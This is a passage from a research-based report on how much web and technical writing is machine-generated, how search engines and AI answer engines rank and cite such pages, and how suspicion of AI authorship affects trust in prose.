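| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Part of the gap comes from where each team set the detector's cutoff. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used a cutoff chosen to roughly match the results of Pangram's commercial version. At that cutoff, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text, and the Pew team didn't correct for either error. If its detector caught 72% of AI text, as Open Pangram did on one large benchmark in the other study, the corrected figure would be (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. If it caught only half, the corrected figure would be about 18%.

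Neither correction reaches 32.8%. The rest of the gap may exist because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text and analysed only the main text of the others. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, the evidence supports a range of roughly a tenth to a third of English pages.

Pew's figure of 35% for newer pages may not represent newer pages as a whole. Only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages gave a publication date in their code, and sites that date their pages, such as news sites and blogs, may use AI more or less than others.

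Some of the change is visible without a detector. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words on pages published in early 2023 to 11.2 on pages published in early 2026. A list of words that models overuse, including "delve" and "pivotal", more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 but has hardly changed since. That could mean that AI's share of new pages stopped growing, or that newer models overuse other words.

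### Half of new articles

Graphite's findings support the first explanation. Mostly AI-generated articles made up 36% of new English articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite sampled 55,400 articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. An earlier version, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, reported in October 2025 that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. It used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of older articles, and its figures were 3.3 points higher on average, which is enough to change which kind is in the majority when the share is near 50%.

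The newer study's detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of test articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If those rates hold for real articles, correcting for the errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers the estimated AI share only from 49.9% to 49.6%. The choice of articles is a bigger concern. Each had to have a date and code labelling it as an article. Publishers often add this code to help search engines, so the sample probably contains a larger share of sites that compete for search traffic than the web as a whole. Graphite sells help with search rankings, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that the line between "AI" and "human" is less clear than Graphite's chart suggests.

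AI's share of all pages can grow even if its share of new articles stays steady. If an archive starts with 1,000 human-written pages and gains 500 new ones a year, half of them by AI, the AI share is 17% after one year and 25% after two. Growth in this example slows each year, but Visokay and colleagues found accelerating growth. Both results could be right if people are publishing more pages than before, or if AI text is spreading quickly on pages that aren't articles, such as shops and business sites.

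### From page scores to a site label

DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, classifies a site using the distribution of Binoculars scores across 15 of its pages. Low scores suggest machine-written text. The system summarises the distribution by the nine scores below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pages fall. A simple classifier then compares a weighted sum of these nine scores with a cutoff. It learned the weights from sites archived in 2014 and from copies of such sites with the main text replaced by model-written text.

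The nine numbers show whether a site's pages score alike, which an average doesn't show. Suppose every page on one site scores 0.85, while half the pages on another score 0.7 and half score 1.0. Both sites average 0.85, but a human may have written half the pages on the second.

He and Govindan applied the system to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and labelled 8,526 of them, or 7.3%, as AI-dominant. The share rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. The fall may not be real, because the last group contains only 2,839 sites and Binoculars misses nearly all text by several of the newest models. No correction can fix the second problem, because if a detector never catches a model's text, its results can't be used to estimate how much of that text exists. He and Govindan therefore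 treat all their figures as lower bounds.

The results also cover only sites with plenty of prose. The researchers started with almost 1.3 million sites, and about 9% had 15 suitable pages.

Some established sites appear to have switched to AI partway through. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with at least four pages dated before ChatGPT's release and four dated after it. On 4,774 (14%) of these sites, the newer pages scored clearly lower than the older ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates, an average of only 334 sites showed the same pattern. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and subjects, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic. A reader who trusted the older articles would have had little reason to suspect a change. DeGenTWeb may not label such a site AI-dominant if enough old pages remain.

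### AI-dominant sites in Bing's results

He and Govindan sent 10,000 queries to Bing between February and August 2025. Each query was the title of a random article from wikiHow, a site of step-by-step guides. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results was on an AI-dominant site, and for 63.5%, at least one of the top 20 was.

Those percentages count queries, so they don't mean that almost half of Bing's results were machine-written. The study identified 2,470 AI-dominant sites, which appeared an average of 6.1 times each. That comes to about 15,000 of a possible 200,000 results, or 7.5%, which is an average of fewer than one per page of ten results.

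But 7.5% is probably too low, because the calculation treats every site the system couldn't classify as human-written. The results led to 59,046 sites, and the system could classify only 18,169 of them, of which 13.6% were AI-dominant.

Bing ranked AI-dominant sites only slightly lower than the other classified sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11, and each AI-dominant site appeared about as often as each of the others. But Graphite, citing a separate study of its own, says that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Bing and Google may treat such pages differently, and Graphite counts articles while He and Govindan count sites.

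How-to queries are only a rough stand-in for technical ones. Someone who searches for an error message may get official documentation, a forum thread or a bug report, none of which is a typical result for a wikiHow title. Pages that consist mainly of commands would also fail the system's test for continuous prose. The queries are over a year old too, and Bing's results and the models people write with have changed since.

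### Owners, advertising and invented authors

Many of the AI-dominant sites in the Bing results had taken over an old web address. Two-thirds already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. A fifth of those had been nearly empty or unused, and another 14% had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. One address belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites stayed active, but their writing changed. On one car-maintenance site, every newer guide opened with a leftover formatting mark of the kind chatbots put around code.

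Sites that switched to AI also seem to have published much faster. The typical one had 2.3 times as many new pages in the archive after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times as many for other sites.

To see how AI-dominant sites make money, He and Govindan compared 10,070 of them with 13,851 other sites. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominant sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertising, affiliate links or something to sell, compared with 59.9% of the rest. Many of the AI-dominant sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, so they weren't all content farms. A plumber who uses a model to describe the firm's services may be publishing accurate information.

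| Feature | AI-dominant sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AdSense advertising | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Selective or higher-paying ad networks | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Links for subscriptions or donations | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and similar tools for keeping readers | 2.3% | 7.1% |

These differences suggest that AI-dominant sites rely more on single visits than on returning readers. That fits with how cheap drafting is, since a page needs only a few visits to repay its cost.

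Shared advertising accounts show that some owners run many sites. Among sites that used AdSense, 17.3% of the AI-dominant ones shared an account with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of the others. The largest group had 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, and had published more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one fictitious person with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. Each of these authors had at least 8,000 posts, which would raise doubts in anyone who glanced at the archive, but a reader arriving from a search engine would see only the name and portrait.

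Another group of 32 sites looked identical and shared the same code. They had no ads, but all linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings. The 32 sites' articles on jewellery, science and other topics apparently existed mainly to surround those links with text.

He and Govindan found no ads, affiliate links or other income on 13.8% of the AI-dominant publishing sites in the Common Crawl sample, so those owners had no obvious motive. Some of the sites looked like hobbies, and others were new or abandoned. One site they found among the Bing results offered Microsoft Word tutorials.

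### What authorship figures leave out

All these studies measure who or what wrote the text, so none of the percentages is a share of bad pages. Dolezal and colleagues also compared monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 to see whether false statements became more common as AI text did. They found no statistically significant link, although most Americans they surveyed believed there was one. The test is weak because it compares only 33 months, and many other things changed over that time. It doesn't show that AI-written pages are accurate, but it is evidence against the idea that a rise in AI text must bring an equal rise in errors. The clearest differences were that AI-written and AI-assisted pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone.

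### Estimates for technical text

The best figures for technical writing are for research papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) studied computer-science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal to publish them. They separated reviews, which include surveys and position papers, from ordinary research papers. The table gives their estimates of the AI-generated share in 2025.

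| Method | Ordinary papers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, titles and abstracts | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Word frequencies in titles and abstracts, corrected | 18.9% | 28.2% |
| Pangram, full text | 16% | 26% |

The second method estimates the share of AI-generated papers in a group from the adjectives the papers use. For papers from 2020 to 2022, it estimated that 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of ordinary papers were AI-generated, when the true figures were close to zero. Elazar and Antoniak used these false-positive rates in a Rogan-Gladen correction. Without the correction, the estimated share would have been much higher for reviews than for ordinary papers, partly because people write reviews in a style that the method misclassifies as AI-generated.

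The full-text figures are lower because many authors seem to use a model for the abstract but not for most of the paper. Only 58% of the papers with a flagged abstract also had a flagged full text. But Elazar and Antoniak checked the full text only when Pangram had flagged the abstract, so they would have missed a machine-written paper with a human-written abstract.

Rates also varied within computer science. Over several years combined, Pangram flagged 10.6% of papers in software engineering and 13.8% in cryptography and security, compared with 7.0% in computer vision and 20.2% in research on computers and society. These figures cover only papers that arXiv's moderators accepted, so the share among all submissions is probably higher.

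The definition of AI use matters as much for papers as for web pages. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full biomedical papers had help from a model in December 2025, whereas the estimate for ordinary computer-science papers is 16%. The fields and dates differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the higher figure includes papers in which a model only polished a single section.

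None of these studies measured tutorials and manuals separately, and research papers are an imperfect guide to them. Researchers put their names on their papers and, unlike content farms, don't earn money from each visit. The machine-written share could therefore be higher among tutorials that compete for search traffic and lower in the official documentation of well-known software.

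## How search engines and AI answers treat machine-written pages

In He and Govindan's test, Bing ranked AI-dominant sites only slightly lower than other sites. A search engine can produce that result without any rule for or against AI text, because most of what it can measure about a page has little to do with accuracy.

### From a published page to a reader

A search engine first finds a page through its crawler, a program that downloads web pages. The crawler follows links from pages it has already found and reads lists of addresses that site owners submit. At this stage the search engine has the page's address, the links that point to it and the rate at which the site adds pages. Content farms buy old domains that already have links pointing to them.

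The search engine then removes menus and adverts, sets aside near-duplicates and stores the rest in an index. The duplicate check may catch an exact copy of somebody else's tutorial, but a model's paraphrase is more likely to get through because few of its sentences match the original.

When somebody types a query, the search engine looks for matching pages in two main ways. Keyword methods such as BM25 favour pages that contain the words of the query, especially rare ones. A neural retriever instead turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and multiplies them together:

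score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *q* is the list for the query and *d* is the list for the passage. A high score means that the query and passage are about similar things. A passage with the wrong command can score as well as one with the right command.

When a server's disk stays full after somebody deletes a huge log file, a person who doesn't know the cause might search for "server disk full what to do". An article with sections on finding large files, deleting logs and monitoring disk space matches that query well, along with a dozen related ones. A short account of a deleted log that nginx still had open would solve the problem, but it matches less closely because the person doesn't yet know to search for open files.

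Next, the search engine ranks the matches. It may use a second model, called a re-ranker, to compare the query with each of the best candidates in more detail, and it can add other evidence such as links and clicks. People click on a result because its title looks promising, so clicks can't show that a backup guide failed months later.

An AI answer engine adds a step to web search. It gives passages from the search results to a language model, which writes an answer and chooses which pages to cite. The model can compare the passages, which helps when one is wrong and the others are right, but not when several pages paraphrase the same mistake.

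### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues started this debate with an experiment in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had the model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (the SciFact collection) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K) without changing their meaning. They then ran ordinary queries on a pool containing both the originals and the rewrites. To check that the comparison was fair, people looked at 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in at least 98% of cases.

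The researchers then compared how often the top result was a correct human passage (*H*) and how often it was a correct machine rewrite (*M*):

relative difference = (*H* − *M*) ÷ (½ × (*H* + *M*)) × 100%

A negative relative difference means that the retriever ranked the machine-written version first more often than the original. ANCE, a neural retriever, ranked the original first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and the rewrite first for 24.7%. Dividing the difference of −9.4 points by the average of the two figures, 20, gives a relative difference of −47%.

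Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the main result and noticed that the four neural retrievers in the original study had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They therefore tested some retrievers before and after that training. The table combines results from both studies.

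| Retriever | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| TAS-B | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever, before MS MARCO | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Contriever, after MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| E5, before MS MARCO | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| E5, after MS MARCO | −37.7% | −17.2% |

These percentages make the preference look stronger than it is because they cover only the top result. Over the top five, ANCE's preference on scientific abstracts shrinks from −47% to −14.2%, since both versions usually appear near the top. Re-rankers had a stronger preference than most of the retrievers. One of them, monoT5, reached −67.3% on the abstracts, although it started from a BM25 list that favoured human text.

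Each rewrite in the experiment competed with its own original, so the test closely resembles the case of LWN's rewritten conference reports. The result doesn't show that a generic AI article would beat an expert's page that contains information the AI article lacks.

Dai and colleagues suggested that retrievers favour machine-written text because it is more predictable. Many retrievers are built on language models, and text with low perplexity may be easier for them to match. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation, but Xion and Nejdl's results count against it. When they measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks, it agreed with relevance at a rate close to chance. Contriever also favoured machine text only after its MS MARCO training, whereas if predictability were enough, it should have done so before the training too.

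Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a much larger test, with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO leaned towards machine text on every collection, although some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences, and one of them, BCE, usually favoured human text.

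The preference for machine text was often small. One of the five retrievers, DRAGON, gave machine text about 54% of the weight in its top five results on MS MARCO, where an even split would be 50%. Training on relevance labels could also reduce the preference. On one collection, Contriever went from strongly favouring machine text to being almost neutral. The training seems to replace varied preferences with a fairly consistent, mostly mild preference for machine text.

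Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine text to the labels in their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable on average than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise relevant passages also learns to favour machine text. These two features can't fully explain the preference, because predictability accounts for only about a tenth of one percent of the variation in the retrievers' scores. But the researchers reduced the preference both by balancing the training examples and by removing part of the numerical representation afterwards, so a search company could do the same.

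### Why an overview can outrank a fix

For technical writing, the choice of a retriever's training examples may matter even more than who or what wrote the page. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, showed that retrievers can learn to favor an irrelevant feature. They added the meaningless marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. In the test, where half of the relevant documents carried the marker, the trained retrievers had more trouble finding the other half. BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, was unaffected.

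They then looked for similar patterns in three leading retrievers. A simple classifier, given only a document's numerical representation and no query, could often distinguish documents people had marked as relevant from documents nobody had judged. The retrievers were worse at finding documents the classifier rated unlikely to be relevant, even for queries those documents answered. The gap remained when the researchers compared pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs matched on features such as length, and it was much smaller for BM25.

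Among answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the three retrievers favoured theoretical answers that built general understanding over practical, step-by-step guides to specific tasks. Valentini and colleagues had a language model write that description from examples, then tested it on new answers, where it identified the right group 74% of the time. They call the link with ranking only an association because they didn't change the retrievers' training.

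If commercial search works in a similar way, a page that explains disk space broadly has an advantage over one that gives the three commands to free it, regardless of who wrote them. Content farms would benefit without trying, because models produce broad explanations easily. But search companies don't publish their ranking models, and they combine text scores with links and other evidence, so we can't infer Google's or Bing's behaviour directly from these experiments.

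### What AI answer engines cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public web interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different URLs. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram's detector labelled 16% of those as AI-generated.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Pangram flagged none of 200 older human texts, but it did not flag 31% of 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If all 105 were AI-generated and the same error rates held for cited pages, the true share would be 0.16 ÷ 0.69, or about 23%.

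*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports much higher figures for ChatGPT. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing agency that counted AI articles on the web. They mostly asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and less often for general advice.

| Study | Questions | Answer engine | Cited sources flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Copilot | 27.8% |
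| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Gemini | 14.7% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Perplexity | 9.4% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | ChatGPT | 7.3% |
| Druck and Smith | Comparisons | ChatGPT, January 2026 | 41.1% |
| Druck and Smith | Comparisons | ChatGPT, June 2026 | 45.8% |
| Druck and Smith | General advice | ChatGPT, January 2026 | 20.6% |
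| Druck and Smith | General advice | ChatGPT, June 2026 | 27.5% |

Much of the gap between the two figures for ChatGPT probably comes from the subject of the questions. Government sites are among the most cited sources on health and climate, while companies publish "best of" lists in bulk to attract customers. The methods differ too. Druck and Smith used GPTZero and counted pages it labelled "mixed". ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of all the sources it cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so it understates the rate among readable pages.

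Most of the AI-generated sources came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Of the sites with at least one such source, two-thirds had exactly one. An answer engine can monitor the quality of a few dozen large sites, but it has much less evidence about a site it cites only once. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure that AI had helped write any of them.

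Neither study checked whether the cited pages were correct, and neither included questions about repairing a server or using a programming library. AI-written pages might appear more often for obscure technical questions, because few other pages answer them, or less often, because official documentation and bug trackers cover them.

A high share of AI-written sources also doesn't prove that the model writing the answer prefers them, since it can only cite what the search step supplies. The evidence on preference is mixed:

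- Druck and Smith found that models cited articles based on their own earlier answers more often than the original sources, even after allowing for quality.
- *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) had different models transform the same retrieved pages. An apparent preference for AI text disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the transformed text still contained the answer.
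- *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* told models who had written each source, and found that they could favour sources labelled as human.

Advice on how to write pages that AI will cite is a growing business, but the advice may not work very well. In Bajemon and Rochet's study of ten current answer engines, summarised in *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026), content scores that ignored the user's question only weakly predicted whether a page was cited. *What Gets Cited* (2026) tested pairs of anonymous pages that differed in one feature, but notes that real products may still favour well-known sites and brands.

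### Google's rule on mass production

Google doesn't ban AI-written pages. In February 2023, Sullivan and Nelson (2023) of its search team wrote that appropriate use of AI was not against its guidelines, but using it mainly to manipulate rankings was. In March 2024, the company replaced its rule on automatically generated text with a broader one on "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created", so the rule also covers pages written by people.

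In its guidance for site owners, Google describes generative AI as useful for researching a subject and adding structure to original work, but warns that using it to make many pages "without adding value for users" may violate its spam policies. In May 2026, as PPC Land reported, the company clarified that these policies also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

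The rule is about the purpose, quantity and usefulness of pages. It applies regardless of who or what wrote them, and it has little to do with whether they are correct. An engineer who publishes one AI-written tutorial containing a dangerous command doesn't break it, and neither does a company that publishes 300 accurate, useful AI-written help pages.

A rule about authorship would be hard to enforce. *SlopShape* (2026) found that a trained detector could identify unedited AI posts on company blogs almost perfectly, but that detection from the wording became unreliable once somebody had reworded them. It gives this as the reason platforms such as Google judge outcomes instead of authorship. Google's quality raters, who assess samples of search results, work on the same principle. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*,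 they should give the lowest rating when they strongly suspect scaled abuse after viewing several pages, even if they can't tell how the pages were made.

A single page from a content farm may seem reasonable, so it matters to look at several. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) also reports on Google research indicating that filters that judge the quality of individual content are no longer enough to catch AI spam. According to Gizmodo, Google uses automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers to find violations, and can rank a site lower or remove it from the results.

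### What happened to 220 sites that used AI tools

The best public evidence on enforcement comes from *It Works Until It Doesn't* (Lily Ray, 2026). Ray has spent more than a decade helping companies recover from changes to Google's rankings, which gives her relevant experience but also a professional interest in warning people about risky methods. She followed more than 220 sites that over a dozen vendors of AI writing tools had presented as success stories, and estimated their search traffic using data from Ahrefs, a company that tracks rankings.

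By May 2026, 54% of the sites had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% had lost at least half, and 22% had lost at least three-quarters. According to Ray, a site typically adds pages rapidly for six to twelve months, its traffic peaks three to six months after its page count does, and most of the traffic gain disappears within the following year.

Some decline was likely whatever Google did, because of how the sites were chosen. Vendors write success stories about customers who are doing unusually well, and many of those would decline anyway. Measuring from the peak adds to the effect, because a site can only be at its peak or below it. Ray had no comparison group of similar sites that didn't use AI tools, and AI summaries have been taking visits from many kinds of site. Some of the sites had deleted the pages themselves. Ray acknowledges that the traffic figures are estimates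 and that she has found a correlation, not a cause.

Other details suggest that Google acted. At least 40 sites began to decline around January 20, 2026, and many of those that ranked their own product first in lists of "best" products lost between 40% and 95% of their traffic by April. In many cases, only the blog or folder that held the new articles lost traffic. A general loss of interest in the companies wouldn't usually affect so many sites at about the same time, or only one section of a site. Google announced no update that month, though, so Google's role remains Ray's inference.

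The declining sites relied on page types that a template can produce in bulk, though people can also write them by hand: comparisons of every pair of products, "What is X?" glossaries, pages that each answer one question, and articles unrelated to the company's business. Ray reports that Google's updates in 2023 and 2024 also hurt small publishers of original, human-written work who had followed search-marketing formulas too closely. A rule that ignores authorship can still wrongly penalize original work that looks mass-produced.

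Late enforcement may also do little to deter the operators who spend the least, because their pages need only a few visits to cover their costs. If Google later pushes the site far down its results, the owner can start again on another domain. The companies in Ray's sample had more to lose, because their own names were on the sites.

Readers can do some of the filtering themselves. Kagi, a paid search engine, lets users block a site from their own results and report AI-generated pages. Browser extensions can hide results from sites on shared blocklists. These tools work best against large sites that somebody has already reported. They are much less useful when searching for a rare error message, because the only result may come from a site the list's maintainers have never seen. Blocking a site that switched to AI may also hide its good older articles.

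### When AI answers draw on AI-written pages

Suppose a model invents an option for a command, and somebody publishes its answer as a tutorial. An answer engine finds the tutorial and repeats the option, now with a citation. More people publish that answer, and the next search finds several pages that agree. Forrester (2026), in *The Web Is Eating Itself And Your Metrics Look Fine*, fears this kind of loop, in which answer engines reward content that degrades their own sources.

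In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the spread of AI-written pages. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries. They then had a small, cheap model, GPT-5-nano, combine some of those pages into new articles, as a content farm might, and added the articles to the pool one at a time. After 20 rounds, two-thirds of the pool was AI-written.

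| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten, BM25 | AI share of the top ten, AI ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, AI ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

AI pages took more than their share of the top results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before. This was partly because about 67% of the AI articles contained the correct answer to these queries, compared with 52% of the original pages, as each AI article combined several originals. The researchers had also told the model to include distinctive keywords from the originals, which helps explain why even BM25 favoured the AI articles.

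Yu and colleagues then tested articles in which a model had deliberately replaced facts with plausible errors. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled 19% of the top ten with BM25. The AI ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them with either ranker, and accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three points. These results are fairly reassuring about common questions, for which ten original pages stayed in the pool throughout, but an obscure technical question may have no good original page.

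Druck and Smith studied the variety of AI answers instead of their accuracy. In the most realistic of their three simulations, a model answered a question ten times from a pool of web pages. A model then turned one of the answers into an article, the article was added to the pool, and the process repeated for up to 30 rounds. Across all three kinds of simulation, 80% of 1,528 runs ended with essentially the same answer all ten times. This didn't happen when no such articles were added.

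One question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every answer listed the same people, including one streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers but not another who had appeared often. Much of this was due to chance, and repeated runs ended with different lists.

The simulation leaves out things that would slow the process on the real web. Nobody publishes new human-written pages during a run, and all the new articles come from the same model's answers to the same question. Druck and Smith also excluded factual questions, for which identical answers would be good. Their finding matters most for technical questions with several reasonable solutions, such as which database to use, where a reader with unusual needs might never hear of the less popular choice.

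Druck and Smith found that the share of pages cited by ChatGPT that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from 38.9% to 42.7% in five months. Researchers haven't measured how many of those pages began as an AI answer, or traced a real error on the live web from an AI answer to a page and back into other answers. Linux Journal's false article about rye-init is a partial example, because a translation stayed in search results longer than the original, but Corbet's account doesn't show whether an AI answer engine ever cited either version.

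## How suspicion changes trust in technical writing

Many readers who couldn't test a tutorial used to judge it by the quality of its writing. Clear, well-organised prose took time and usually some grasp of the subject. Now that anyone can get such prose from a language model, some readers have begun to distrust it. That distrust also affects authors who know their subject and check their work.

### Why good prose counted as evidence

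In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can be evidence of ability even if it has no other use. The action has to be worth its cost to able people but not to others. For a polished article, the condition is:

cost to an expert < reward < cost to a non-expert

Suppose an editor pays $300 for any polished tutorial. An expert needs two hours to write one, and a non-expert needs ten, mostly to look things up. If both value their time at $40 an hour, the tutorial costs the expert $80 and the non-expert $400. Only experts gain by writing one, so the editor can treat polish as proof of expertise.

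| Situation | Cost to an expert | Cost to a non-expert | Who sends a polished draft | Chance that its author is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | $80 | $400 | 20 experts | 100% |
| A model halves everyone's time | $40 | $200 | 20 experts, 80 non-experts | 20% |
| A model writes the draft in 15 minutes | $10 | $10 | 20 experts, 80 non-experts | 20% |

When a polished draft costs everyone the same to write, polish no longer distinguishes experts from non-experts. This can happen even while a cost difference remains. If a model halves everyone's writing time, a draft still costs a non-expert $200, five times what it costs an expert. But the reward is more than $200, so the non-expert writes the draft anyway.

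Polished writing is an imperfect sign of expertise, because some experts write badly and some non-experts write well. If 60% of 20 experts and 10% of 80 non-experts could produce polished drafts, an editor would receive 12 from experts and 8 from non-experts, so 60% of the authors would know the subject. Once everybody can produce one, that share falls to 20%, the same as if the editor had picked people at random.

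Fluent prose is as easy to read as before, but it is no longer evidence of the author's expertise. Judging expertise by it was also unfair to experts who struggle to write in English.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this has happened in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before a journal accepts them) from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To find papers written with a model's help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for the model's vocabulary in newer abstracts.

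Researchers who began using language models went on to post more papers than similar researchers who hadn't. The increase was 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

The researchers measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. For each preprint from 2023 onwards, they checked whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024, as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. The same pattern appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

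Signalling theory predicts that the link between complexity and quality will disappear, but not that it will reverse. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research, but the reversal has other possible explanations. Their method misses papers whose authors heavily edited a model's text, so complexity in the papers it detects may partly reflect a lack of revision. Referees may also have marked papers down for sounding machine-written, in which case the reversal would partly reflect their suspicion.

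The study doesn't prove that models caused either change, because researchers chose whether to use them. It also examined only abstracts, and its data predate today's much stronger models. But it is good evidence that by 2024 readers could no longer treat elaborate scientific prose as a sign of good work.

### Applications for coding jobs

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 people. The data also include how long each applicant spent writing, which readers never see.

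A language model scored how well each proposal fitted its job, on a scale from 0 to 18. Five of the nine questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, and these counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English. A proposal copied almost word for word from the same person's earlier application got no points for tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
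|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | No detectable change |

Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job description and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore useful evidence of effort, and employers were willing to pay more for people who sent one.

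In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals made with it averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort. Employers could still tell proposals apart, since scores were more spread out than before, but the differences were much less informative. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, though employers couldn't see it.

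Galdin and Silbert also built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to simulate what would happen if written proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of applicants got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. These figures don't come from hiring records, and the real change was probably smaller because employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

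An editor choosing between pitches from strangers is in much the same position as these employers. Someone reading a finished tutorial has one advantage over both, because they can test its instructions.

### What readers do when they suspect AI

A 2026 survey asked 668 people how they respond when a technical blog post seems AI-written or AI-assisted. On a five-point scale of how much it mattered to them, 85% chose the maximum. They could select several responses:

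| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Leave immediately | 78% |
| Avoid the author in future | 71% |
| Vote the post down where possible | 57% |
| Try to finish but lose interest | 17% |
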